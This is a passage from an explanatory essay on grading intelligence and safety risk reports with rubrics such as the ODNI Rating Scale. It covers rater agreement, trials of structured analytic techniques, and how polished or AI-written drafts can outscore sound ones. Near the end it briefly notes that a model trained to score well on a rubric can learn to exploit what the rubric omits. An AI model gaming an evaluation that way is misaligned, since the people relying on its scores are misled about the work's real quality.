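The researchers also used a statistic called Cronbach's alpha to measure whether scores on the eight criteria rose and fell together. It averaged 0.606, which they describe as "questionable". Two criteria, visuals and accuracy, correlated weakly with the others, and removing both raised alpha to 0.71. Choosing criteria only to raise alpha would therefore mean dropping the accuracy standard. The researchers defend removing only the visual criterion. A criterion that correlates weakly with the others may be badly written, but it may also measure something they miss.

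### Forty-five minutes of calibration

Marcoci and colleagues had already run two smaller experiments in London, published in 2018. They tested whether calibration, in which raters practise together and settle their differences, would make scores more consistent.

In the first experiment, 41 postgraduate students had about half an hour to read the scale and ask about its terms. Nearly all then graded two reports, so each of the 27 reports had three raters. In the second, 36 other students split into groups of two or three and spent 45 minutes agreeing on grades for a practice report. Working alone, each student then graded one of 13 reports.

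| | Without calibration | With calibration |
|---|---|---|
| ICC, three raters per report | 0.294 | 0.612 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.330 to 0.654 | −0.101 to 0.894 |
| Correlation with experienced evaluators | 0.293 | 0.614 |
| Average gap between two raters, out of 24 points | 5.4 | 4.1 |

Forty-five minutes of practice appears to have doubled students' agreement with each other and with more experienced people. But two students who graded the same report still differed by about four points out of 24 (last row).

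The ICCs are weak evidence about whether raters agree, because their confidence intervals are so wide. The second interval runs from no detectable agreement (zero or below) to excellent agreement (0.894). It is based on only the ten reports that had three raters, because some students did not show up. The two intervals also overlap heavily, so calibration may have made no difference.

The design probably made the improvement look larger than it was. The researchers chose the 13 reports because they had produced the lowest agreement in the first experiment, when their ICC was about zero. Some of that disagreement must have been due to chance, so agreement on the same reports would probably have risen the second time even without calibration.

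The other problem is that students who had practised together then graded the same report. Suppose one group settled on a harsh reading of the scale and another on a lenient one. The first group's report would get three low scores and the second group's three high ones. The ICC would count that gap as a difference between the reports, although it came from the groups. A better design would have given the members of each group different reports.

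Differences in harshness between groups would tend to weaken the correlation with experienced evaluators, so its rise from 0.293 to 0.614 is the better evidence that calibration helped, though it still rests on 13 reports. The experienced evaluators were also members of the research project who knew the problems well, had discussed them at length, and had produced the reports while testing the writing platform. Their agreement was high, at 0.794 for three raters. But the students may have been learning to see the reports as this team did, which isn't quite the same as learning to recognise good reasoning.

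The practice helped students agree more about uncertainty, alternatives, implications and visuals. They still disagreed substantially about sourcing, logic and accuracy, which most readers of an intelligence report would consider at least as important. More practice might fix this, or intelligent people may judge the same argument differently on these standards.

Agreement also depended on how the researchers combined the marks. They tried adding up the points, and they tried a stricter rule under which a report had to reach a minimum level on every criterion to earn each overall grade. Among three calibrated raters, agreement was 0.612 with addition and 0.491 with the stricter rule. Between two raters on all 13 reports, it was 0.473 with addition and 0.514 with the stricter rule. There were too few reports to show which method is more reliable.

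### Do the experiments agree with each other?

The London figure of 0.612 and the Melbourne figure of 0.366 measure different things. The London confidence intervals are consistent with the reported ICCs only if those ICCs are for the average of three raters. The Spearman–Brown formula converts them to single-rater ICCs of about 0.12 without calibration and 0.34 with it.

So a calibrated student in London (0.34) was about as reliable as a calibrated rater in Melbourne (0.37). The studies used slightly different versions of the ICC, and the London estimate is very imprecise, so the closeness is partly luck. Still, neither study gives any reason to rely on one person's grade, and Marcoci and colleagues also advise against having a lone analyst assess a report. They describe the effect of calibration on individual raters as negligible. The converted figures suggest some improvement, but the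 experiment was too small to establish whether calibration helped.

### Real reports and professional raters

These experiments used no intelligence officers as raters and no real reports. Professionals might agree more, since they know the jargon and have used the scale many times. Marcoci and colleagues expect this, partly because all new analysts are supposed to take a course built around the standards. But the Pentagon's inspectors found gaps in training, which makes greater agreement less certain. Real problems are also messier than ones that come with all the necessary information, and two officers may bring different background knowledge to the same report.

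The ICC also depends on the mix of reports. It is the share of total variation that comes from differences between reports, so it falls when the reports are more alike, even if the raters are no more erratic. The Melbourne reports varied a lot. Users of the writing platform had rated 40 of them, and the ratings ran from 10 to 85 out of 100. Finished intelligence reports have been through several editors and probably vary less. Halving the variance between the Melbourne reports, with everything else unchanged, would have lowered the ICC for one rater from 0.366 to about 0.22.

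This is a particular concern for AI drafts because ten drafts from one model, written to the same template, may differ very little in structure and tone. The raters in Melbourne could tell a careful report from a careless one, but they might struggle to rank these drafts consistently, especially if the only important difference is a wrong fact in one of them.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of either study with intelligence officers and real reports. ODNI keeps its evaluations in a database. If it also keeps the grades the two evaluators gave before conferring, it could calculate their agreement without running an experiment.

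Later research has mostly tried to replace the scale. *Help improve reasoning evaluation in intelligence*, a call for volunteers from a University of Melbourne group, describes a planned randomised comparison between the Rating Scale and a new method, the Reasoning Stress Test. Raters using the new method look for particular kinds of flaws in the reasoning instead of scoring nine virtues. This should be quicker, but the group acknowledges that it ignores whatever else a report does well. The call gives no results.

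Raters can also choose the better of two arguments instead of scoring each on a scale. Marcoci, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments*, tested this with 279 short arguments that teams had written to support their answers to reasoning problems. Novices recruited online agreed on 71% of their choices, and people with expertise in judging reasoning agreed on 81%. Raters who guessed between two options would agree about half the time. Correcting for chance in the same way as kappa gives roughly 0.41 for the novices and 0.62 for the experts.

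We can't compare these results directly with the ICCs because the task and the texts were different. The method also produces only a ranking, so an agency could use it to pick the better of two AI drafts but would need another standard to decide whether the better draft was good enough to send.

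## Do better marks for reasoning go with correct answers?

The experiments on the ODNI Rating Scale tested whether raters give the same report the same grade, but not whether reports with higher grades are more often right. An agency that uses the scale to decide which reports are fit to send assumes they are, as does anyone who has a model check drafts against the tradecraft standards.

Reports with better marks for reasoning are plausibly more likely to be correct, since a writer who weighs the alternatives and is honest about weak sources should make fewer mistakes. But a writer can also reason carefully from false information, or guess correctly without taking much care. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of ODNI scores with outcomes, so the evidence is indirect.

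### Picking the better of two arguments

The closest test is the paired-comparison study by Marcoci and colleagues. They reasoned that if good arguments tend to lead to the truth, people who pick the better-argued of two answers should usually pick the more accurate one.

Teams of 5 to 21 volunteers had 48 hours to solve 17 problems with known answers. Some of the problems were standard test questions in logic or reading comprehension. Others asked where someone had taken a photograph, or how many sweets were in a jar. Each team wrote a rationale for its answer. The raters, 218 novices and six experts who had taught logic, chose the better justified of two rationales for the same problem without being told which answers were right.

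Novices picked the rationale with the more accurate answer 62.2% of the time and experts 74.4%, while guessing would give 50%. The gap is partly due to differences in the problems they judged, because experts saw only nine of the 17. On those nine, with accuracy calculated slightly differently, novices scored 66% and experts 76%.

The researchers also calculated how often each rationale won its comparisons and correlated this win rate with the accuracy of the answer. The correlation was 0.41 when experts chose the winners and 0.34 when novices did. The correlation between a rationale's word count and accuracy was 0.27, so grading by word count alone would have been not much worse than using the novices' choices.

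These results may overstate how well raters would do on risk documents. The rationales stated their answers, so a rater who could solve the problem only had to pick the team with the same answer. That probably explains why novices were right 98% of the time on a visual puzzle that 94% of teams had solved. Someone grading an assessment of the threat to insulin pumps can't work out the answer and look for a match.

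Even an easy problem could mislead the novices. On one critical-reasoning question, 86% of the answers were correct, but novices picked the more accurate rationale only 36% of the time. So few answers were wrong that one persuasive mistake could explain the 36% figure.

The researchers also trained a statistical model to predict from the wording which rationales would win. It did fairly well on new rationales for problems in its training data. On new problems, its scores tracked accuracy at best about as well as a word count did.

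### The flying licence problem

The experts' worst result came from a probability problem. A game-show contestant meets a mystery person drawn at random from two groups of 100 people. In Group A, 20% have a flying licence, and in Group B, 60% do. The mystery person does not have a licence. What is the probability that this person belongs to Group A?

There are 80 people without a licence in Group A and 40 in Group B, so the answer is 80/120, or 67%. One team's rationale counted people in this way and got it right. Another team defined its symbols, stated Bayes' theorem and worked through the formula:

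0.2 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 0.25

That is the correct probability for somebody who *has* a licence. The second rationale looks more rigorous, and a rater who didn't check which question it answered could easily prefer it.

Only 7% of the answers to this problem were correct, which would mean one of the 15 that raters saw. Experts chose the more accurate rationale 44% of the time and novices 52%. In most pairs both answers were probably wrong, so raters had to choose the less wrong one. Marcoci and colleagues suggest that the shortage of good answers made it harder for the experts to tell better reasoning from worse. That explanation is reasonable, but an agency most needs its graders to recognise a sound argument when nearly everyone else has got the answer wrong, as most of the US agencies did about Iraq.

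### Two sets of percentages

An earlier conference paper on the same experiment, *Measuring Quality of General Reasoning* (Marcoci, Webb and colleagues, 2022), reports higher overall figures: 68% for novices and 78% for experts. The choices are the same, but the researchers counted them differently.

| How the choices are counted | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Journal paper's overall figure | 62.2% | 74.4% |
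| Plain average of the journal paper's figures for each problem | 65% | 81% |
| Conference paper's overall figure | 68% | 78% |

The conference paper scored the choice that most raters made on each pair, then gave every problem equal weight. The journal paper scored each rater's choice separately and appears to have pooled all the choices. Pooling gives more weight to problems with many usable pairs. A problem that nearly every team solved has few usable pairs, because the researchers excluded pairs in which both answers were equally accurate.

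Taking the majority view of three novices also helps a little. Only two experts judged each pair, so a majority vote could not settle their disagreements in the same way. In the conference version, the experts scored 45% on the flying licence problem, and leaving it out raises their average from 78% to 82%.

An agency that wants to know how far to trust one person's choice should use the journal figures. Whichever figures it uses, the study validates paired comparison and not the ODNI Rating Scale, because the raters had no list of standards and awarded no points. A rater who adds up marks for sourcing, uncertainty and visuals might identify the right answer more or less often than these experts did.

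### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Graders can also give credit for following an approved procedure. Intelligence agencies teach structured analytic techniques, set procedures meant to reduce errors of judgement. One of the best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), devised by CIA veteran Richards Heuer.

The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, and marks in each cell whether the evidence is consistent with the hypothesis. The analyst then picks the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. This method is supposed to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

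Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested ACH on 50 analysts at a UK intelligence organisation. They randomly chose half to learn the technique in a half-day session and then use it, while the other half worked as they liked. All the analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They were given 12 pieces of evidence about him, such as the language he spoke, and figures for how common each was in each tribe. The best answer was the Conda tribe, with a probability of 46%.

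| | ACH group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 pieces of evidence | 92% | 68% |
| Considered how informative each piece was | 80% | 32% |
| Tested the conclusion against a change in assumptions | 60% | 4% |
| Took account of the tribes' sizes | 12% | 52% |
| Chose the correct tribe | 36% | 33% |

The ACH group would have scored much higher than the other group on a rubric that gave points for covering the evidence, weighing it and testing assumptions. But its members were barely more likely to be right, and neither group did much better than the 25% expected from guessing.

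The Conda tribe made up 30% of the population and the Acanda tribe 5%, and their final probabilities were 46% and 8%. Dividing each tribe's final probability by its share of the population shows how strongly the evidence favours it. The result is about 1.5 for Conda and 1.6 for Acanda, so the evidence favours them almost equally. Conda is the better answer because it has six times as many members, and ACH has no step for taking this into account. That can't fully explain the poor results, though, because the control group used the population figures far more often and did no better.

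With so few analysts, the trial can't rule out a large effect in either direction. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 24 percentage points worse with ACH to 29 points better. The task also supplied the four hypotheses, so the trial could not show whether ACH prompts analysts to think of possibilities they would otherwise miss. Only five of the 25 analysts in the ACH group followed the rule to rely solely on evidence against each hypothesis. The trial therefore tested ACH as people use it after half a day's training, which is probably what matters to an agency, but did not quite test the method Heuer designed.

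Dhami and colleagues argue that ACH would do even worse on real problems, which are messier. This is debatable, because the neat task may have put ACH at a disadvantage. The task gave exact percentages, which suit a calculation, but ACH reduces them to a coarse scale of consistency.

### Other trials of structured techniques

The other published trials of ACH are not encouraging either. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) examined the probabilities that the same 50 analysts gave for the tribes. The ACH group's were marginally less accurate and less coherent, meaning they broke the rules of probability more, for instance by not adding up to 100%. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) used evidence from sources of varying reliability, which is closer to real intelligence work, and again found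 no gain in coherence. Karvetski and Mandel worked on both papers, but Martha Whitesmith, working separately, reported in 2019 that ACH did not reduce confirmation bias in an intelligence scenario.

Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock offered an explanation in a 2018 critique of structured techniques. The techniques assume bias runs in one direction, so a warning against overconfidence may make analysts underconfident. Splitting one judgement into dozens of small ones also gives them more chances to be inconsistent. The UK trial fits the point about inconsistency. Only one of the 25 ACH users applied the scoring rule the same way throughout, and nine reached a conclusion that did not match their own table. In the control group, all 16 analysts whose working could be checked reached conclusions that matched it.

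Supporters of the techniques can reply that accuracy isn't the only aim. Gustafson argues in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* that the techniques force analysts to set out their reasoning and challenge their assumptions. The nine mismatched conclusions are some evidence against this, because the tables did not show how those analysts actually reached their conclusions. But a reviewer could catch each mismatch only because the analyst had drawn a table.

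Some techniques have had better results than ACH. Stephen Coulthart's systematic review of research on techniques including ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy found that conflict between analysts tends to improve their work. It also found that weighing evidence seems to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis. If so, the 19 ACH users who broke the rules by counting evidence on both sides may have been right to do so. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Structured Analytic Techniques (SATs)* (2023) reports that a method for defining analytical questions improved accuracy, especially when participants went through it twice. The gain came from noticing and interpreting important information, which is useful but doesn't guarantee the right conclusion.

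Agencies adopted most of these techniques without such tests. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016), a RAND study, found that the agencies had made little effort to learn whether the techniques improved analysis. In a small sample of reports, those that used the techniques tended to consider a broader range of outcomes. That should earn a report more marks for alternatives under the tradecraft standards, but it doesn't make the main judgement any more likely to be correct. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) argues that agencies should combine the techniques with forecasting methods. This would at least produce predictions that somebody could score.

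### Intelligence reports against a prediction market

Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, scored the predictions in real intelligence reports. They drew 99 questions about future events from 41 reports dated 2012 to 2014. Each report was a consensus of respected analysts from several agencies and was widely considered high quality. One question, in a fictional example from the paper, is whether fighting between two groups will kill at least 100 people within a week. The researchers also had the questions posted on an internal prediction market, where intelligence staff bet points on events and the price serves as the probability.

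The reports mostly gave likelihoods in words, so five experienced analysts estimated the probability each report implied. The average gap between probability and outcome was 0.416 for the reports and 0.302 for the market. A 70% forecast for an event that happens, for example, has a gap of 0.3.

Neither result is impressive. The published tallies show that only about 18 of the 99 events happened, so someone who said "no chance" every time would have had an average gap of about 0.18. That method would serve an intelligence agency badly, since it would miss every war, but its score shows how much the reports seemed to overstate the likelihood of events. Readers thought the reports gave 24 of the events a probability of around 70%, and eight of those happened.

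The reports did no better on the 28 questions that kept wording closer to the reports' own, with an average gap of 0.427. This suggests that their poor results didn't come from the way the researchers turned vague warnings into narrow questions, even though a country can become more violent without 100 people dying in a week.

Mandel (2019), in the commentary *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, attributes much of the reports' apparent inaccuracy to the task of interpreting them. The five analysts gave their own forecast for each event just before estimating what the report implied, and the two had a correlation of 0.52. Mandel argues that the analysts could not put their own opinions aside. Their own forecasts were about as accurate as the market's, so it would be odd for them to find much worse forecasts in specialists' reports unless interpreting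 the reports added errors.

The correlation alone doesn't prove that readers' opinions affected their estimates, because any two sensible forecasts of the same events will tend to agree. In this study, the correlation between one reader's own forecast and a different reader's estimate of what the report implied averaged about 0.26, compared with 0.43 when both came from the same reader. So readers' opinions probably did affect their estimates, but by less than the 0.52 suggests.

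Policymakers have to interpret the wording too. On 22 of the 83 questions that at least two analysts answered, their estimates of what the report implied differed by 50 percentage points or more. If one experienced reader takes a passage to mean 20% and another 70%, the report has not expressed its uncertainty clearly, even if its writers had an accurate number in mind.

The reports may still have helped readers make better forecasts. Mandel compared Brier scores, which average the squared gap between probability and outcome, so lower is better. The readers' own forecasts scored 0.194 before they read the reports and 0.150 afterwards, while the market scored 0.188. In 37 cases, a reader moved away from the probability the report seemed to imply, and in 32 of them the new forecast was more accurate. One reader started at 60%, thought the report implied 75%, and went down to 25%. Stastny and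 Lehner infer that readers learned something from the analysis that its forecasts did not reflect. Across all the questions, though, forecasts improved in 113 cases and got worse in 91, a difference that could be due to chance.

A grader could therefore judge a report by whether its own forecasts come true or by whether its readers forecast better after reading it, and the two tests may give different results. This study doesn't show which of these outcomes the tradecraft standards predict. The reports had a good reputation, but nobody compared rubric scores for the 41 reports with their accuracy.

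### What a direct test of the rubric would need

A direct test would compare rubric scores with outcomes for the same reports. Mandel has proposed part of this design as a fairer way to compare ordinary analysis with the market. Analysts would answer a fixed set of forecasting questions in their usual way, stating their probabilities as numbers or in the seven terms that Directive 203 allows. This would remove most of the guesswork about what a report meant.

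Raters would then have to grade the reports before anyone knew the outcomes, because it is hard to be fair to an argument that turned out to be wrong. Several analysts should write about each question. Otherwise, reports on easy questions might get high marks and prove accurate simply because the questions were easy.

The test would also need a lot of reports, since noise in the grades hides part of any real relationship. Suppose that the true correlation between quality of reasoning and accuracy is 0.4. The correlation that researchers could expect to see is

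0.4 × √(reliability of the grades)

With the average of three raters like those in Melbourne, the correlation is about 0.31, and researchers would need roughly 80 reports for an 80% chance of detecting it. With a single rater, it is about 0.24, and they would need roughly 130. In practice they would need more reports than this, because one or two forecasts per report are a noisy measure of an analyst's accuracy. They would also want a separate score for each standard, because clear statements of uncertainty might go with accuracy while good charts do not, and a total would hide this.

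Able analysts may both write better and forecast better, so even a strong correlation would not show that writing to the rubric makes reports more accurate. To test this, researchers would have to randomly assign some analysts to write to the rubric, as Dhami and colleagues did with ACH.

A rough version of the correlational test might need no new reports or grades. If the Melbourne researchers kept a record of which of their 64 reports reached the right solution, they could compare it with the rubric scores they already have. ODNI could do something similar by checking which forecasts came true in reports it graded years ago.

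## Do rubrics reward looking complete over being right?

Rubrics can reward looking complete over being right, especially when raters add up points. A polished report with a fatal mistake can then outscore a plain, correct one. Some raters in the Melbourne experiment complained that the ODNI Rating Scale gave too much credit for appearances, but no published experiment seems to have measured how many points a risk document gains from its appearance.

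### What a rater can check in a minute

In the insulin pump's hazard analysis, the control for a flat battery is an alarm at 20% charge. Almost anyone rating that row can see in seconds that it has a cause, a harm and a control. To find out whether the control works, an engineer would need a pump and several nights to measure how long the pump lasts on the remaining 20% while an app keeps reconnecting to it, and to test whether the alarm wakes people up.

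Raters short of time will mostly do the first kind. The Melbourne raters graded 16 reports a day. In an eight-hour day, that allows half an hour per report, or less than four minutes for each of the eight standards, including reading time.

Tim van Gelder, a member of the Melbourne research group, argues in a blog post about the Rating Scale that grading a report properly could take as much work as writing it. For example, raters using the scale must judge whether a report assesses plausible alternatives and the assumptions behind them. To know whether the report has the right ones, raters have to work them out independently. Van Gelder suspects that tired or bored raters settle for superficial signs, such as how often a report labels something as an assumption.

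Omissions are even harder to penalise, because a missing hazard has no row for the rater to mark down. Some scoring methods even reward omission. Suppose a rater gives each row of a hazard analysis 0 to 3 points and takes the average. Nine rows get 3 points each, but the tenth, about the app draining the battery, gets 1 because the engineer was unsure of the cause. The average is 2.8. If the engineer deletes the tenth row, the average rises to 3.0, and the company loses its only warning of the failure that hurt people. Adding up the points instead would remove this incentive, but the engineer could then gain points by padding the table.

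A list of expected hazards can help a rater find some omissions, but only if the rater also reads what the assessment says about each hazard, since the fire hazard that destroyed the Nimrod had an entry.

Completeness is still some evidence of quality. A row with no control may reflect a gap in the design, and an analyst who gives no confidence level may not have thought about it. Even length can be informative, as word counts were in the paired-comparison study. So a rater who checks only whether items are present will do better than chance, but will miss the errors that a careful writer can make.

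### A wrong report with 21 points and a sound one with 16

Eight of the nine tradecraft standards have levels worth 0 to 3 points, so the simplest total is out of 24. The Rating Scale gives no numbers for the levels of the ninth standard, accuracy, so this total leaves it out, as van Gelder points out. The scale includes no guidance on whether raters should add up the marks, but van Gelder thinks managers will always be tempted to reduce them to one score.

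Suppose a health ministry asks two analysts how likely criminals are to attack insulin pumps in the next year. Both know that there are no recorded attacks. They also know that the pumps do not log which phone sent a command, so an attack would probably be recorded as a malfunction.

The first analyst writes a polished report with charts, a section on alternatives and a box describing the sources. In the box, the analyst notes that the pumps don't log who sent a command. But the analyst concludes, with high confidence, that an attack is "very unlikely" because nobody has recorded one, and that the ministry doesn't need to act. This doesn't follow, because the records would look the same even if there had been attacks.

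The second analyst writes two plain pages. They explain why the records can't settle the question, judge an attack unlikely because it would take skill and earn criminals little, and state that confidence is low. They recommend that manufacturers start logging where commands come from. A rater might score the two reports like this:

| Standard | Polished report | Plain report |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | 3 | 2 |
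| Uncertainty | 3 | 2 |
| Distinguishing | 3 | 2 |
| Alternatives | 3 | 2 |
| Relevance | 3 | 3 |
| Logic | 0 | 3 |
| Consistency | 3 | 2 |
| Visual | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 21 | 16 |

This rater noticed the mistake and gave the lowest possible mark for logic. A rater who missed it could have given the polished report all 24 points. The ministry will act on the unsupported conclusion, yet the first analyst loses only as many points for the mistake as the second loses for leaving out the charts. Van Gelder makes the same point about reports that contain "howling errors of logic" but are excellent in all other respects.

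Giving logic more weight would help, but it would have to count nearly three times as much as any other standard. If logic counts *w* times as much as each other standard, the polished report still gets 21 and the plain one gets 13 + 3*w*, so the plain report wins only if *w* is more than 8/3. Somebody would also have to choose the weights, and van Gelder notes that the right ones probably vary from one kind of report to another. An agency could avoid this particular result by making sound logic a condition of passing.

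### What the Melbourne raters noticed

After grading their 64 reports, the Melbourne raters answered a questionnaire and joined a three-hour focus group. One rater felt the scale rewarded "just putting headings and separating information", even when the writer had separated it badly. Another said that if a report had very weak evidence for a claim, a box-ticking rater might call it good because it contained evidence, while a rater who cared more about quality might call it poor. If some raters ticked boxes and others didn't, that could also explain part of their low agreement.

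A third complaint was that a report could score very well because it presented a clear message, even if it didn't address the question. The relevance standard should catch this, but it is only one of eight. A report can also discuss at length what its findings mean for the reader without answering the reader's question.

The raters also thought the scale penalised people for trying. A report that stated a probability without explaining it would get "fair", while one that explained its probability wrongly could score lower. This has some merit, since a wrong explanation can mislead and a rubric that never punished mistakes would be useless. But the unexplained probability may rest on the same mistake, which the reader then cannot spot. If the first analyst in the pump example had written only "very unlikely", there would have been no bad inference to mark down.

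Analysts who know how the scale works therefore have a reason to explain less. The Melbourne researchers worried that this could make analysts too cautious. In May 2026 an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief warned more generally that tradecraft can become a bureaucratic performance.

Raters with experience of marking essays were lukewarm about how useful the rubric was for separating the quality of the reasoning from the quality of the writing. Of the 14 who answered this question, eight called it fairly useful, four somewhat useful and two only slightly useful.

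These comments are direct evidence because they come from people who had just used ODNI's scale on intelligence-style reports, but they are only impressions. The researchers did not report how many marks the headings earned or how many high-scoring reports missed the question, though they could still compare the headings in the 64 reports with the scores.

There is also some evidence to the contrary. In the London experiments by Marcoci and colleagues, experienced evaluators assessed the reports without the Rating Scale, and van Gelder says the students' scores from the scale were still broadly in line with theirs. That would be surprising if the students had given marks only for headings, unless headings impressed the evaluators too.

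### Gemini and Copilot on the Rating Scale

People wrote all of those reports. In ODNI-supported research, John Borek and Seth Marcotte used the same scale to grade output from Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, and compared the results with those of human analysts. According to the University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026), the models struggled to describe the quality of sources, express uncertainty, and separate facts from assumptions and judgements. They rated highest on alternatives, relevance and logic.

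The university's summary gives no scores, sample size or description of the raters. The order of the standards is still informative, but it doesn't show how big the differences were or whether the models beat the analysts at anything.

The low scores may reflect real weaknesses. The three low-scoring standards all require a writer to take information apart and keep track of where each piece came from. The false report about the Chinese ship seems to have come from a similar weakness.

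Cybersecurity research also supports this reading. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) tested models on three stages of a threat analyst's job: sorting 488 articles by relevance, following leads through 55 web pages, and drafting a report. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review that discusses the results, says the models were adequate at sorting but got worse at each later stage. When they had to work out who was behind a complex attack and write it up, none was good enough for analysts. Some of the models were from GPT-4's generation, and newer ones would probably do better.

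The high marks may instead reflect fluent writing. The university calls the three highest-scoring standards "communication-related". Language models write clearly and will readily produce a section on alternatives, whether or not it contains the alternative that matters. The London students still disagreed substantially on some standards, including logic, after practising together, so a high mark for logic may not mean much. The marks for logic and alternatives may even reward the same thing, because intelligence analysts often argue for the best explanation of the evidence, and van Gelder notes that they can't do this well without comparing alternatives.

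But if raters were simply rewarding form, the models should also have done well on the other three standards, because a model can easily write "our confidence is moderate" or label a sentence as an assumption. Either the drafts lacked these phrases, or the raters didn't give credit for the phrases alone. If the phrases were missing, the low marks may reflect the prompts more than the models' ability, and one extra instruction might raise the marks. Researchers could test this by giving the models the standards, grading the new drafts, and having someone who knows the sources check whether the confidence levels and labels are right.

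The low marks probably deserve more trust than the high ones. A rater who gives a report 0 for sourcing can point to the claims that have no source, while one who gives it 3 for logic may only have failed to find a flaw. An agency could reasonably use the low marks to decide where a draft needs work, but it would be unwise to skip checking the argument because the logic mark was high.

### An 18-point lead for AI essays

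A study of school essays shows in more detail where an AI draft's points can come from. Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, analysed marks for 30 argumentative essays in Korean. School students wrote six of them, and GPT-4o and three other models wrote 24. Three undergraduates majoring in Korean language and literature marked every essay on 16 criteria, for a total out of 100. The AI essays led by 18.35 points on average. Here are the average marks, with some of the criteria grouped together:

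| Criteria | Maximum | Students | AI | AI lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and standard usage | 10 | 5.3 | 10.0 | 4.7 |
| Register (suitably formal language) | 5 | 1.4 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| Thesis, evidence and counterarguments | 30 | 15.7 | 24.8 | 9.1 |
| Organisation | 10 | 5.4 | 9.1 | 3.6 |
| Creativity | 20 | 5.8 | 2.0 | −3.8 |
| Vocabulary, sentences and natural phrasing | 25 | 19.8 | 21.0 | 1.2 |
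| Total | 100 | 53.4 | 71.8 | 18.35 |

Park and Han calculate that the first two rows, spelling norms and register, account for 44.7% of the AI essays' lead. By the same arithmetic, thesis, evidence and counterarguments account for about half of the lead, and organisation for another fifth. These shares add up to more than 100% because the students scored higher on creativity, which reduces the AI essays' lead. Without the spelling and register criteria, the AI essays would still have led by about 10 points out of 85.

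The criteria for evidence were whether it was appropriate, sufficient and deep. They did not explicitly require it to be true. For counterarguments, an essay got 1 point if it had none, 3 if it introduced one, and 5 if it also dealt with it in depth. The AI essays averaged 2.96, about the score for only introducing one.

This evidence applies to risk documents only by analogy, and in some ways the analogy is poor. The AI essays led by 24.75 points at the elementary school level and by 8.63 at the high school level, though each level had only two student essays. Professional analysts can generally spell, so AI drafts would gain much less over them on that criterion. The readers also helped write the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier batch came from AI, and they guessed the source of each new essay as they marked it. They agreed so little about creativity that the students' lead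 on it is uncertain.

All three readers gave every AI essay full marks for spelling, so that criterion could not distinguish one AI essay from another. The same problem probably carries over to hazard analyses. If every AI draft has a severity column, a point for having one will not help an engineer choose between a sound draft and a dangerous one.

The HAZOP study offers more direct evidence that AI drafts can look better than they are, because its AI-generated worksheets closely resembled an expert's even though most of their scenarios were invalid. However, the resemblance was only textual similarity, and human raters using a rubric might have scored the worksheets lower.

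### Do detailed rubrics help raters find errors?

Supporters of rubrics could plausibly reply that vague criteria cause these problems and that more detailed ones would help raters find the mistakes. In the trial of competing hypotheses, for instance, the tables exposed conclusions that didn't match them. But no published study seems to show that raters find more errors in risk documents when they have a more detailed rubric.

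The Rating Scale is already very detailed, and the Melbourne raters still complained of box-ticking. Van Gelder thinks it gives novices too little guidance and experts too much. An expert can often go straight to the weak point in a report, and having to consider every attribute gets in the way.

In education research, Rezaei and Lovorn (2010) compared grading with and without a rubric for graduate students' writing in social science. They found that raters with a rubric still paid more attention to mechanics, such as spelling and grammar, than to content. They concluded that rubrics may not make grades more reliable or valid unless raters learn how to design and use them. This evidence, too, applies to risk assessments and threat models only by analogy, and it concerns rubrics in general rather than especially detailed ones. Humphry and Heldsinger (2014) were surprised by how little empirical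 research had tested whether rubrics capture a complex skill as a whole.

Some newer studies come closer to the subject but measure something else. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) measured how closely a model grader's scores for security reports agreed with those of veterans from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks. It did not measure how many errors either of them caught. Ten of the reports were also unsuitable for testing error detection, because the researchers had chosen them from a set written by a language model after discarding the low-quality ones.

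*CyberThreat-Eval* scores accuracy and comprehensiveness separately, so a high score on one can't hide a low score on the other. The researchers' system improved the models' drafts on the six criteria overall, though some versions scored slightly lower on comprehensiveness. An analyst might gladly accept that trade, but a combined score would not show it. However, GPT-4o gave the scores, so drafts with higher accuracy scores may not actually be more accurate.

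A fairly simple experiment could answer the question. Researchers would write four versions of one report, polished and plain, each with and without the same planted error, and give each version to different raters. In the pump example, the four totals would be:

| | Sound logic | Fatal error |
|---|---|---|
| Polished | 24 | 21 |
| Plain | 16 | 13 |

In this invented example, polish raises the score by 8 points and the error lowers it by 3. Real raters might deduct much more for the error. If half of them used a short rubric and half a detailed one, the researchers could also see whether raters deducted more for the error under the detailed rubric.

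## What changes when a model writes or applies the rubric?

A model can apply a rubric to every line of a long document at little cost, and its grades match experts' grades fairly well when it can compare the draft with an expert's answer. Without that answer, models have done little better than guessing in the main test of their judgement. Having a model write the rubric would also save experts many hours, but without help a model tends to miss the specific criteria an expert would include. If developers then train a model to score well on the rubric, it can learn to exploit whatever the rubric leaves out.

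### Checking every item

STPA can produce 320 loss scenarios for a small system. If a rubric has four criteria for each scenario and an engineer needs two minutes per criterion, grading one draft takes 1,280 checks, or about 43 hours. Most engineers would grade a sample instead, and might miss the one scenario in which the app drains the insulin pump's battery. A model could check all 320 overnight, and again after every revision. Van Gelder suspects that human raters settle for superficial signs because they get bored, which wouldn't happen to a model.

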